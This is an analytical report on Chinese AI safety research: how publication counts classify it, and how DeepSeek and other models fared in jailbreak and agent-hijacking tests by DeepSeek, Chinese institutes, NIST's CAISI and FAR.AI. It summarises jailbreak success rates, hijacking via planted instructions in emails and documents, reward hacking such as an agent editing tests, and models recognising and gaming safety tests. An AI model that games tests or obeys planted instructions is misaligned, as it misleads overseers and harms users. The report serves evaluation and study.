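| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Out: too late | Out: too late | Out: too late | Out: not a paper from these conferences |
| Zhang Bo and colleagues (2020) | Uncertain | Probably out | Out: too early, no frontier model | Out: journal article |

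The momentum attack belongs in CSET's cluster on adversarial examples. It also fits ETO's definition, which names research on adversarial inputs. It appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018, so it would have qualified for ETO's earlier editions but is too old for the period ETO now covers. Concordia would exclude it whatever its date, because it attacks image classifiers. The same Tsinghua group later used closely related methods on Google's Bard, and Concordia's survey includes that study because of its target.

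Li and Zhang's paper is in English, explains neural networks and falls within the period ETO covers, so ETO should include it. It appeared at ICML in 2023, so it was among the papers that the tracker's language model processed. The model then had to classify a study of small networks as either safety research or reliability and explainability research, and either choice would be defensible. Chinese interpretability research can therefore look larger or smaller in the tracker depending on how the model separates the two classes, which people also disagree about.

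Qwen-Scope is too recent for three of the counts, and whether new editions would include it depends on their criteria. ETO's definition covers explainability, but its guidance makes articles that emphasise benchmark results less likely to qualify, and the Qwen team reports many such results. Concordia's 2024 survey gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models. The Qwen models would meet that standard, but they would be less likely to qualify if "frontier" meant the most capable models of 2026, since the largest has 35 billion parameters. Someone who selected papers by their authors' aims might also exclude Qwen-Scope, because the Qwen team presents it mainly as a tool for developers.

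Zhang Bo's article is the hardest case. Toner and Acharya's sources included Chinese journals, but the article discusses chess programs, a quiz-show computer and the brain as well as adversarial examples, so its citations could have placed it in a general AI cluster that they didn't count. ETO requires only an English title or abstract, and many Chinese journals print both, so an article in Chinese can still qualify. The bigger obstacle is that the article proposes a direction for the whole field, while ETO excludes research agendas and is less likely to accept articles that mainly reframe a problem. One of the best-known Chinese arguments for robust and explainable AI may therefore be missing from every count.

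None of the four counts is certain to contain more than one of these works. Each leaves out some of them for sensible reasons, though the reasons differ. Adding the counts together would not fix this, because papers that fit two definitions would be counted twice and papers that fit none would still be missing.

### Whether Chinese researchers neglected alignment

In a talk in February 2022, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia said that many Chinese safety researchers concentrated on robustness and interpretability instead of topics closer to alignment, such as goal specification. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and goal specification means stating that intention in a form a machine can follow. The same month, Toner and Acharya reported that Chinese researchers had taken up interpretability much less than robustness and were far behind the Americans.

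Ng's statement about interpretability is compatible with Toner and Acharya's, though the first seems to describe a Chinese strength and the second a weakness. Ng was talking about the mix of topics within China, while Toner and Acharya were comparing countries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China publishes 60 papers on robustness, 30 on interpretability and 10 on alignment, while the United States publishes 80, 90 and 50. Nine in ten Chinese papers are then about robustness or interpretability, which fits Ng's remark. China is also fairly close to the United States in robustness and far behind in interpretability, as Toner and Acharya found.

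Ng's remark could still be wrong, since she was giving an informed impression and offered no count. Concordia was promoting alignment in China at about that time, through lectures and translations, so she had good reason to notice its absence and perhaps some reason to stress it.

Toner and Acharya's study is little help in testing Ng's claim. The closest topic they measured was reward learning, where China's output grew significantly between 2015 and 2019 and put it third, behind the United States and the European Union. This is weak evidence against Ng, because much of the research was about robots that learn by watching people, and a laboratory could publish many such papers without taking an interest in whether a powerful system would pursue the right goals. Toner and Acharya also doubted how well this research fitted the idea of AI safety.

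By May 2024 alignment was the most common topic in Concordia's own database. This alone does not show that Chinese researchers had changed their priorities, because Concordia's rule excluded studies of small models, and therefore much of the robustness and interpretability research that Ng had probably been thinking of. Its alignment category was also broad, including methods for making a model forget unwanted information and a study of whether a model's values carry over from one language to another.

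There was probably a real shift as well. Developers use people's feedback to train chatbots to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, so by 2024 Chinese companies with chatbots had a commercial reason to work on alignment, which few companies had in early 2022. This research doesn't always address the problem Ng had in mind, because a team can make a chatbot follow instructions more reliably without studying what would happen if the instructions left out something important.

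To test her claim properly, someone would have to sort one large set of Chinese papers, including those on small models, by topic and year under a single definition. Concordia's public list would be a good start for the large models. Most of the extra work would be finding the earlier and smaller studies that its rules left out.

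## Tests of DeepSeek's models by the company, Chinese institutes and the US government

To show whether Chinese companies' released models are robust, somebody has to attack them and publish the results, because paper counts can't show this. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models, is a useful case because the company, Chinese institutes and the American government have all tested them. For versions of one DeepSeek model, the published failure rates under jailbreaks run from 4 to 94 per cent. Most of that difference comes from whether the tester attacked the model alone or the model behind DeepSeek's filter.

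### DeepSeek's own results

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. The company published its safety results eight months later, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The journal's news story, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, describes R1 as probably the first big language model to go through peer review. In response to reviewers, the team added details about the training data and safety, and toned down descriptions that made the model sound human. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, said that without such openness "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks".

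Peer reviewers usually question a paper rather than rerun its experiments, so publication in *Nature* doesn't mean that anyone outside DeepSeek confirmed the figures. DeepSeek did take its scores on four public safety tests from HELM, an independent platform at Stanford. It ran two more public tests itself, and the jailbreak test used DeepSeek's own questions.

To build the jailbreak test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They combined these at random with jailbreak prompts from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample, its classifications matched human ones more than 95 per cent of the time.

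| Model | Unsafe replies to plain questions (%) | Unsafe replies under jailbreak (%) | Refusals under jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
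| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

The filter is part of DeepSeek's online service. It compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the service sends the conversation and eleven written safety standards to V3, an earlier DeepSeek model, and withdraws the reply if V3 finds a violation. People who download R1 and run it themselves have to build their own filter. DeepSeek advises them to do so and has published the full instructions it gives V3.

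With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe replies than any rival company's model, but mainly by refusing. Every question in the set touches on a risk, so the test doesn't show how often the filter blocks ordinary requests. DeepSeek wrote both the keyword list and the questions, so the filter may work less well on questions written by somebody else.

DeepSeek attributes the poor results of open models to people running them locally without such a filter. The missing filter can't explain why R1 did so much worse than V3, because DeepSeek tested both without it and built both on the same base model. The difference must come from how DeepSeek turned the base model into R1, or from the reasoning that R1 writes out. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 35 out of 100 for safety with its reasoning included and 58 with the reasoning hidden, so some of the unsafe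 material was in the reasoning rather than the answer.

DeepSeek describes its results more favourably than its tables justify. It says R1 is exceptionally good at handling questions about illegal behaviour, but this is true only with the filter, when 6.6 per cent of its replies were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9 per cent were unsafe, the highest share of any model compared. Another test, in 50 languages, gave five points for a safe reply, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe reply. A system that refused every question would score 80 per cent, more than R1 without the filter (74.2 per cent) or GPT-4o (75.2 per cent).

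DeepSeek's definition of an unsafe reply is also broad, like the word *anquan*. The eleven standards forbid help with weapons and cybercrime, but also advice on getting round network restrictions and predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes. They require replies to comply with "local policies". None of the 28 kinds of risk concerns an AI system that deceives its developers or escapes their control. The post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* presents a commentary on the *Nature* paper that lists limited safety evaluation among the study's faults. That criticism is fair for the risks of deception and loss of control, which DeepSeek's list leaves out.

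### Reward hacking and the V4 model card

DeepSeek has also published work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on the measure its developers use in training without getting better at the task. In an example from the R1 supplement, the model's reward kept rising during training while its results on programming contests got worse.

Reward hacking can be more serious in an agent, which has more ways to cheat. For example, an agent that earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests might learn to edit the tests. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing such behaviour. Safety researchers worry about reward hacking because it shows a system pursuing something other than what people intended. But a company that sells coding agents would want to fix it anyway, since customers want code that works. Progress on reward hacking is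 no evidence of resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking, because reward hacking requires no outside attacker.

In April 2026, within days of releasing its V4 series, DeepSeek published a model card (DeepSeek 2026), a document describing a model's design and properties. The card identifies two models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. These details matter when comparing tests, because a result for one version may not hold for another. The R1 supplement is still useful to outsiders for other purposes. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for instance, quotes it on where the company's training data came from.

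### CAICT's anonymous results

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released safety assessments of 15 models in July 2025. Two of the models were from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from the GLM series of Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to ChinAI, the assessments tested the models' safety and security in coding. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. It did not name the two high-risk models but gave their scores on each test.

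An outsider can work out from the totals that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were medium or high risk, because only four models were in the two better classes. This follows from how many models Alibaba had in the test and doesn't show that they were worse than the others. The totals don't show how DeepSeek's two models did. Both could have been among the best four, or they could have been the two high-risk ones.

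CAICT named DeepSeek in a joint test with Ant Group, the payments company. They found that 6 per cent of the full-sized R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The finding is consistent with DeepSeek's own HarmBench results, in which R1 looked safer when its reasoning was hidden. But the two tests measure different things, and "sensitive" in a Chinese test may include political material that a foreign tester would ignore.

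CAICT also found that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 had a 200 per cent rise in its rate of harmful output when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. Identifying this model as R1 would be a guess. R1's unsafe replies rose by about 240 per cent in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, but that was a different test, and R1 was not the only Chinese reasoning model of that year. The percentage is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a 200 per cent rise could mean going from 1 per cent to 3 per cent or from 30 per cent to 90 per cent.

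ChinAI also reports that researchers at Peking University found a different sort of weakness in R1. Certain inputs, including an ordinary-looking phrase about paths in a tree and strings of random characters, could make the model keep reasoning indefinitely. The model produces nothing harmful, but whoever runs it has to pay for the computing. A test that counted only unsafe replies would miss this problem.

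CAICT's results are easy to confuse with one another. Its work from early 2025 included a separate test of hallucination (stating false things as fact), which also covered 15 models. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, reported that all of them had a hallucination rate above 10 per cent. Ding at first concluded that CAICT had narrowed its safety testing to hallucination, but corrected himself after finding the coding assessments in another CAICT report. Ding is a specialist who reads Chinese, so readers who depend on English summaries will probably miss more published results than he does.

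For the 2026 round, CAICT planned to test registered companies' products, including AI smartphones, agents and coding models, in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The certificates would link results to named companies, but probably mostly good results, because a company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. So much depends on companies volunteering because Chinese rules on frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to an interview with Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan cited by ChinAI.

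### Shanghai AI Lab's risk zones

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) studies about 20 Chinese and Western models, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI. It mostly examines what a model could do, rather than how easily an attacker can break its safeguards. It covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems.

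The laboratory places each model in a green, yellow or red zone for each risk. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were green, but "certain reasoning models" were yellow. The abstract does not name them, so it is unclear from the abstract whether R1 was one of them.

The laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, covers five of the areas in more detail. It adds harder cyber scenarios and examines what can go wrong when agents expand their own memory and tools. The researchers also tested ways to reduce the risks, which makes the update more useful to developers than ratings alone.

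A model can receive a green rating for cyber offence and still have a very high jailbreak rate, because jailbreaking a model that cannot plan a serious attack does limited damage. This protection disappears as models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same.

### The claim that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack

The best-known figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

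According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

The 12-fold figure describes only R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so it is not an average for DeepSeek, let alone for Chinese AI. NIST's announcement doesn't say which of the four American models count as frontier models. It also gives the ratio without the underlying rates. Agents could be hijacked 12 per cent of the time compared with 1 per cent, or 60 per cent compared with 5, and the ratio would be the same. A business deciding whether to use the model needs the rates and would have to look for them in CAISI's full report.

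An average over several tasks can also hide the results for the dangerous ones. In an earlier post on testing for hijacking, CAISI recommended looking at results task by task and allowing repeated attempts, since a real attacker can try again. It also advised testers to keep developing new attacks, because a system that withstands the known ones may have other weaknesses.

In a separate test, CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, and R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This ratio is also about 12, so the two results are easy to confuse.

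Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's service, so DeepSeek's filter played no part. The results are relevant to a business that runs the model itself without adding protection, but they don't show what would happen to someone using DeepSeek's app.

### Tests of V4

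R1-0528 is now old, and no published figure for V4 corresponds exactly to the 12-times ratio. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April and published the results in May, but only for capability and cost. V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, although DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had made the gap look more like two months. CAISI fixed its benchmarks, some of which were not public, before it saw the results. Developers can also choose flattering tests when they report on safety.

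FAR.AI, the research group outside China whose earlier jailbreak results agreed with Concordia's ranking, tested V4-Pro's safeguards in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* reports that the group's three kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every domain it tried. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, the service that connects other companies' software to the model, so the result can't be due to an outsider running the model without its usual protection. It doesn't show that the filter tested with R1 was useless, because the API and the app may have different safeguards.

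CAISI examined agent hijacking again in July 2026 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which included DeepSeek V4 for comparison. The agents worked with invented emails, calendars and documents in which CAISI had planted attacks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, chose the most effective for each model, task and route of attack, and then measured how often it worked on new scenarios. This reasonably approximates an attacker who practises first. In a second test, a program searched for attacks tailored to each model.

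None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also seemed to resist the tailored attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models, which include V4. V4's scores appear only in charts, so readers can only estimate them.

CAISI says it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any safeguards, and tested the American models with their public safeguards in place. It warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services could give different results, particularly for security. It points out that anyone with a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse, so a jailbreak test shows only the minimum a determined user could achieve.

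V4 Pro may also be able to detect when it is being tested. South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) describes a Singapore laboratory's finding that Chinese models have begun to recognise tests. In its reasoning about one scenario, V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look more robust than it is. A model could also look less robust than it is if it complies with a strange request because it treats the request as having no real consequences. Both errors can affect hijacking tests that use invented emails.

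### Where the results agree

| Tester | DeepSeek version | Test | Result for DeepSeek | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1 | Jailbreaks | 85.9% unsafe | Exact figure |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | R1 with filter | Jailbreaks | 4.3% unsafe | Exact figure |
| CAICT, 2025 | Two models | Safety in coding | Unknown | Totals for 15 models |
| CAICT and Ant Group, 2025 | R1 | Sensitive content in reasoning | 6% | Exact figure |
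| NIST, 2025 | R1-0528 | Jailbreaks | Responded to 94% of requests | Exact figure |
| NIST, 2025 | R1-0528 | Agent hijacking | 12 times the American rate | Ratio in the announcement |
| FAR.AI, 2026 | V4-Pro through the API | Attacks on safeguards | 98–100% success | Range |
| CAISI, 2026 | V4 | Agent hijacking | Probably less robust than GLM-5.2 | Charts |

DeepSeek and CAISI agree on the most important point, that R1 without a filter is very easy to jailbreak. They used different questions and attacks, and CAISI tested a later version, so their figures of 85.9% and 94% are close partly by luck. But a Chinese company and an American government office are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction, and DeepSeek had nothing to gain by exaggerating its own model's weakness.

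American models also did better in both tests, but by different margins. In DeepSeek's test, R1 was about three to seven times as likely as the American models to give an unsafe reply under a jailbreak. In CAISI's test, the ratio was about 12. CAISI tested newer American models than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek also counted a reply as unsafe if it broke any of a wide range of rules, while CAISI counted responses to openly malicious requests.

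Concordia AI's monitoring platform also rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as safer than the Chinese ones. That supports the general ranking but can't confirm the figures in the table, because the platform reports a combined risk score rather than an attack success rate.

CAICT's risk classes cannot be compared with the other results. Even if CAICT named the two high-risk models, a "high risk" rating in coding would not translate into a rate of successful jailbreaks. The Chinese and American tests can also score the same reply in opposite ways. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, and counted this as a fault. A reply that follows the Party's line could fail CAISI's test and, for the same reason, meet DeepSeek's standard on local policies.

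### What the testers stand to gain

DeepSeek benefits if people think its models are safe to use, and its choice of tests and its commentary reflect that. Its unflattering figures are therefore more convincing than its flattering ones. But it did have a reason to publish the result for R1 without the filter, since the contrast makes the filter look effective and places the responsibility on companies that run the model without one.

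CAICT depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests, so it has a reason not to name them. It also has close ties to the government. ChinAI notes that one of CAICT's 2025 safety reports had four authors, who were affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The anonymous results may still be accurate. A company might agree to a more thorough test if it knows that a bad result won't appear under its name, but customers can't use anonymous results to choose a product.

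Shanghai AI Lab develops its own language models, so it has rated competitors. It also has ties to the other Chinese testers. According to AI Safety in China, its director chairs a group whose vice-chairs include a CAICT representative, and the lab based its study on a framework it wrote with Concordia. Concordia has in turn worked with Z.ai, the developer of GLM, which employs three of the eight contributors to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026). A favourable score for a Z.ai model on Concordia's platform would need checking against another organisation's test.

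CAISI's position is openly political. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes another reaction, that Chinese models are "easier to subvert". Both statements omit that the results were for models without a filter.

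CAISI's later work suggests that politics doesn't determine its measurements. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35 per cent less money, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Its praise for GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking didn't favour American companies either. The political pressure is more likely to influence which countries' models CAISI evaluates and how ministers describe the results.

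### Why a weak model does not prove weak research

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base and tested them on the same questions, but V3 gave unsafe replies to 36.4 per cent of the jailbreaks and R1 to 85.9 per cent. The company's researchers can't have been much worse at their jobs when they trained R1. The difference more likely reflects the company's aim for R1, which was better reasoning. R1's results therefore don't show that Chinese researchers are bad at robustness.

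Good research may also have no connection with the model in question. The Tsinghua group's STAIR method made a small American model, Meta's Llama, far more resistant to jailbreaks. DeepSeek could not have used it for the original R1, because the researchers' experiments included a model derived from R1. Even when a method is available, a company may decide that it costs too much, delays a release or makes the model refuse too many harmless requests. The staff who test a model may understand its weaknesses but lack the authority to withhold it. DeepSeek's jailbreak test was thorough enough to expose R1's vulnerability, and the company published the result months after releasing the model.

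CAICT rated at least five of Alibaba's Qwen models medium or high risk in its 2025 assessment, but those ratings are not evidence about the quality of Qwen-Scope, Alibaba's later interpretability research.

A strong result also doesn't prove that good research is behind it. With its filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe replies under jailbreaks than OpenAI's o1, but the filter is just a list of keywords and a second model with written instructions. That is sensible engineering, but it adds little to the understanding of why models fail. GLM-5.2 withstood all 31 public hijacking attacks, which might mean that Z.ai has found a better training method or that it trained the model on those attacks or very similar ones. The same model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working software exploit, so its robustness depended heavily on how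 the request looked.

Z.ai had published no results of its own on agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2. The model still resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals, so the lack of published results was not a sign of weakness in that area. It also means that outsiders can't tell which of Z.ai's methods, if any, explains the result.

Outsiders can connect a model's robustness with research only if the developer names the methods it used and publishes results with and without each one. DeepSeek did this for its filter, which reduced unsafe replies under jailbreaks from 85.9 to 4.3 per cent in the company's test. The company published no such comparison for R1's safety training.

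## How Chinese research reaches foreign readers

What foreigners learn about Chinese research depends partly on where it appears. Some is published in journals and at conferences, and some on WeChat, China's main messaging app, where organisations also post articles, or on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. DeepSeek published R1's jailbreak results in a British journal, where English readers could find them. CAICT published its tests of 15 models in a Chinese report, and even Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI overlooked them at first.

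| Channel | Example | What gets through | What usually doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| English papers and preprints | Tsinghua's momentum attack | Methods and main results, often with code | Failed attempts, and whether companies use the method |
| Chinese journals and theses | Zhang Bo's article on third-generation AI | Long arguments and surveys | Everything but the abstract, for readers without Chinese |
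| WeChat and Zhihu posts | CAICT's invitation to its 2026 tests | Announcements, opinions and quarrels | Posts that somebody has since deleted |
| Textbooks | University courses on machine learning | What students learn, and in which terms | Recent results |
| Standards documents | TC260's framework | Official requirements, sometimes with an English text | Whether companies follow them |
| Unpublished company work | Any use of Qwen-Scope inside Alibaba | Nothing | Everything |

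### What appears only in Chinese

Chinese computer scientists publish a great deal in English. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society, had corresponding authors in China. That year China overtook the United States in the number of papers at NeurIPS. Tsinghua was the largest contributor, followed by Google and Peking University, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

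The amount of AI research that appears only in Chinese is much harder to estimate. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) gives an estimate that the CNKI database holds more than 90 per cent of the scholarly publications that appear in China, but the estimate doesn't cover how many of them concern AI or have an English version. Toner and Acharya's informal search suggested that little work on robustness and interpretability exists only in Chinese.

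The important Chinese-only documents are mostly proposals, funding calls and official test reports, while Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Alibaba publish their new methods in English. This difference may arise partly because foreign analysts tend to look for policy in Chinese and for methods in English.

There is less evidence about quality. Authors have a career reason to send their strongest technical work to well-known conferences, which would leave weaker papers for Chinese journals. However, Zhang Bo chose a Chinese journal for one of his best-known articles, and plenty of weak work is also published in English. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a review by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 of a large AI conference held in Germany in August 2026, reports that Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers and that the conference accepted 541 of them (about 13.3 per cent).

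### Access to CNKI since 2023

Most foreign readers of Chinese journals and theses rely on a university library that subscribes to the database CNKI. In June 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began investigating CNKI. The regulator's grounds, according to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, were that CNKI held "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies. From 1 April 2023 CNKI suspended foreign access to theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, but journal articles remained available.

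Sources give different reasons for the CNKI suspension. *Select CNKI resources undergo temporary suspension*, a notice from the University of California's digital library (CDL), describes an audit under Chinese law on cross-border data. Times Higher Education attributes the suspension to an apparent directive from the security services. *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023), from the Society for Chinese Studies Librarians, refers to new oversight requirements from the internet regulator. These explanations are compatible, since the regulator could have used a data law to address a security concern. None suggests that AI was the particular target.

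The effect of the CNKI suspension depended on the subscriber. Readers at Hong Kong Baptist University would keep both journals and theses, according to HKBU Library's *Access to certain CNKI databases suspended from 1 April 2023* (2023). Lingnan University Library (2023), also in Hong Kong, announced on 10 July that its thesis databases were working again. The University of California began to regain access only in mid-March 2024 and had all the theses back by April, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024).

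Theses on computing were among the last to become available to foreign readers again. CNKI divides theses into ten subject series. East View, which distributes CNKI in North America and Britain, at one stage still listed seven of them as suspended in its *Chinese regulatory actions impact map*, when literature, education and economics had already returned. One of the seven was series I, which East View's *China Doctoral Dissertations* (2024) identifies as electronics and information science. A thesis on AI would most likely be in that series.

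By April 2024 foreign subscribers could again download theses and conference proceedings, although East View still listed patents as suspended. In January 2026 East View offered more than 500,000 doctoral dissertations. The main obstacles now are therefore the subscription cost and the language. The year without access probably did little harm to foreign readers of robustness and interpretability research, because the main papers were available in English elsewhere. It would have mattered more to someone studying a laboratory through its students' theses, which can describe failed experiments that a short conference paper leaves out. The Baptist University notice came nine days before the suspension, which showed libraries how quickly they can lose access.

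### The 2020 rules on research evaluation

In February 2020 China's science ministry told institutions to stop judging researchers by how many papers they had published. For basic research, assessors were to look at a few representative works instead, and in principle at least a third of these papers should come from Chinese journals. Alone, this rule could make good work harder for foreign readers to find, but the ministry also counted papers presented at top conferences, in China or abroad, as high-quality work. That makes a big difference in computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

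There is little sign that the rules drew computer scientists away from foreign venues. The Chinese figure at ACM doubled from 2020 to 2025, and the Chinese lead at NeurIPS came five years after the rules. Chinese output was growing anyway, so these figures can't show what would have happened without the rules.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, grades conferences A, B or C, and 雷峰网 reports that universities link these grades to promotion and performance reviews. The federation recently lowered IJCAI, the conference in Germany, from A to B, but Chinese authors still supplied more than 60 per cent of submissions. 雷峰网 concludes that people may overestimate the grades' influence. That may be right, but a paper takes months to write, and some authors had probably chosen IJCAI before its grade changed.

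Paper counts still matter, at least for students. *100多位高校教师倡议“慢科研”，学生们反问：“我慢得下来吗？* (侯, 2026) reports on an appeal that Han Xiaoguang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, launched in October 2026 with more than 100 other teachers of computing and AI. They asked colleagues not to select graduate students by how many papers they had. Han had interviewed an undergraduate who was first author on a paper submitted to ICLR but struggled to explain what problem it addressed. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments in two months. Some students replied that the signatories themselves turned down applicants without papers. The appeal concerns graduate admissions rather than staff assessment, so it isn't a direct test of the 2020 rules, but it does give foreign readers a reason not to assume that Chinese research is growing as fast as the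 number of papers.

### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook barring papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers many more restrictions than the conference has to enforce. Anyone who followed the link would have concluded that companies such as Huawei and SenseTime could no longer take part.

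Chinese scientific bodies reacted within days. CCF asked Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to the conference and reviewing for it, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, stopped accepting applications for money to attend and announced that it would not count papers at NeurIPS 2026 as representative works in its evaluations. The organisers apologised four days after publishing the handbook. In NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), they blame a miscommunication with their lawyers and say they never meant to go beyond what the law requires.

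The rule changed less than one might expect from the dispute. Global Times quotes the original clause as excluding "Specially Designated Nationals" (the people and organisations on one US sanctions list) and their affiliates. NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, still excludes them but now states that everyone else may submit. A company that appears only on another US list can therefore submit papers.

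CAST kept its position after the apology. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would seem "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. He added that national bodies had asked the organisers of Chinese conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. This was one person's impression, weeks before the May deadline. If Chinese conferences do attract stronger papers, foreign readers may have to follow less familiar conferences, though the papers may still be in English.

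The break was only partial. The organisers invited Liu Tieyan, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, to speak in Sydney on 8 December. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first invited speaker at the main conference to hold a post at a mainland university or research institute. One invitation is little evidence of how many people stayed away, and a comparison of Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026 would be much better.

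Researchers who avoid a conference can still post a preprint, though large groups now have to plan their submissions. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier. The limit applies in every country, and co-authors can divide the submissions among themselves, so it should delay some Chinese papers but not keep them off arXiv.

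### Travel and personal contact

Foreign researchers can read a Chinese paper without meeting its authors, but then they can't ask which experiments failed or whether a company adopted the method. New Chinese exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), they allow the authorities to stop people from leaving the country if they suspect them of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". It isn't yet clear how officials will apply the rules to researchers.

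Reports of other restrictions rely on anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May 2026, reported that some AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. In September, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that the curbs also covered the spouses and children of certain executives. The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg either time. The reports don't establish how many people need approval, so they don't show that the researchers behind Qwen-Scope, for example, cannot attend conferences.

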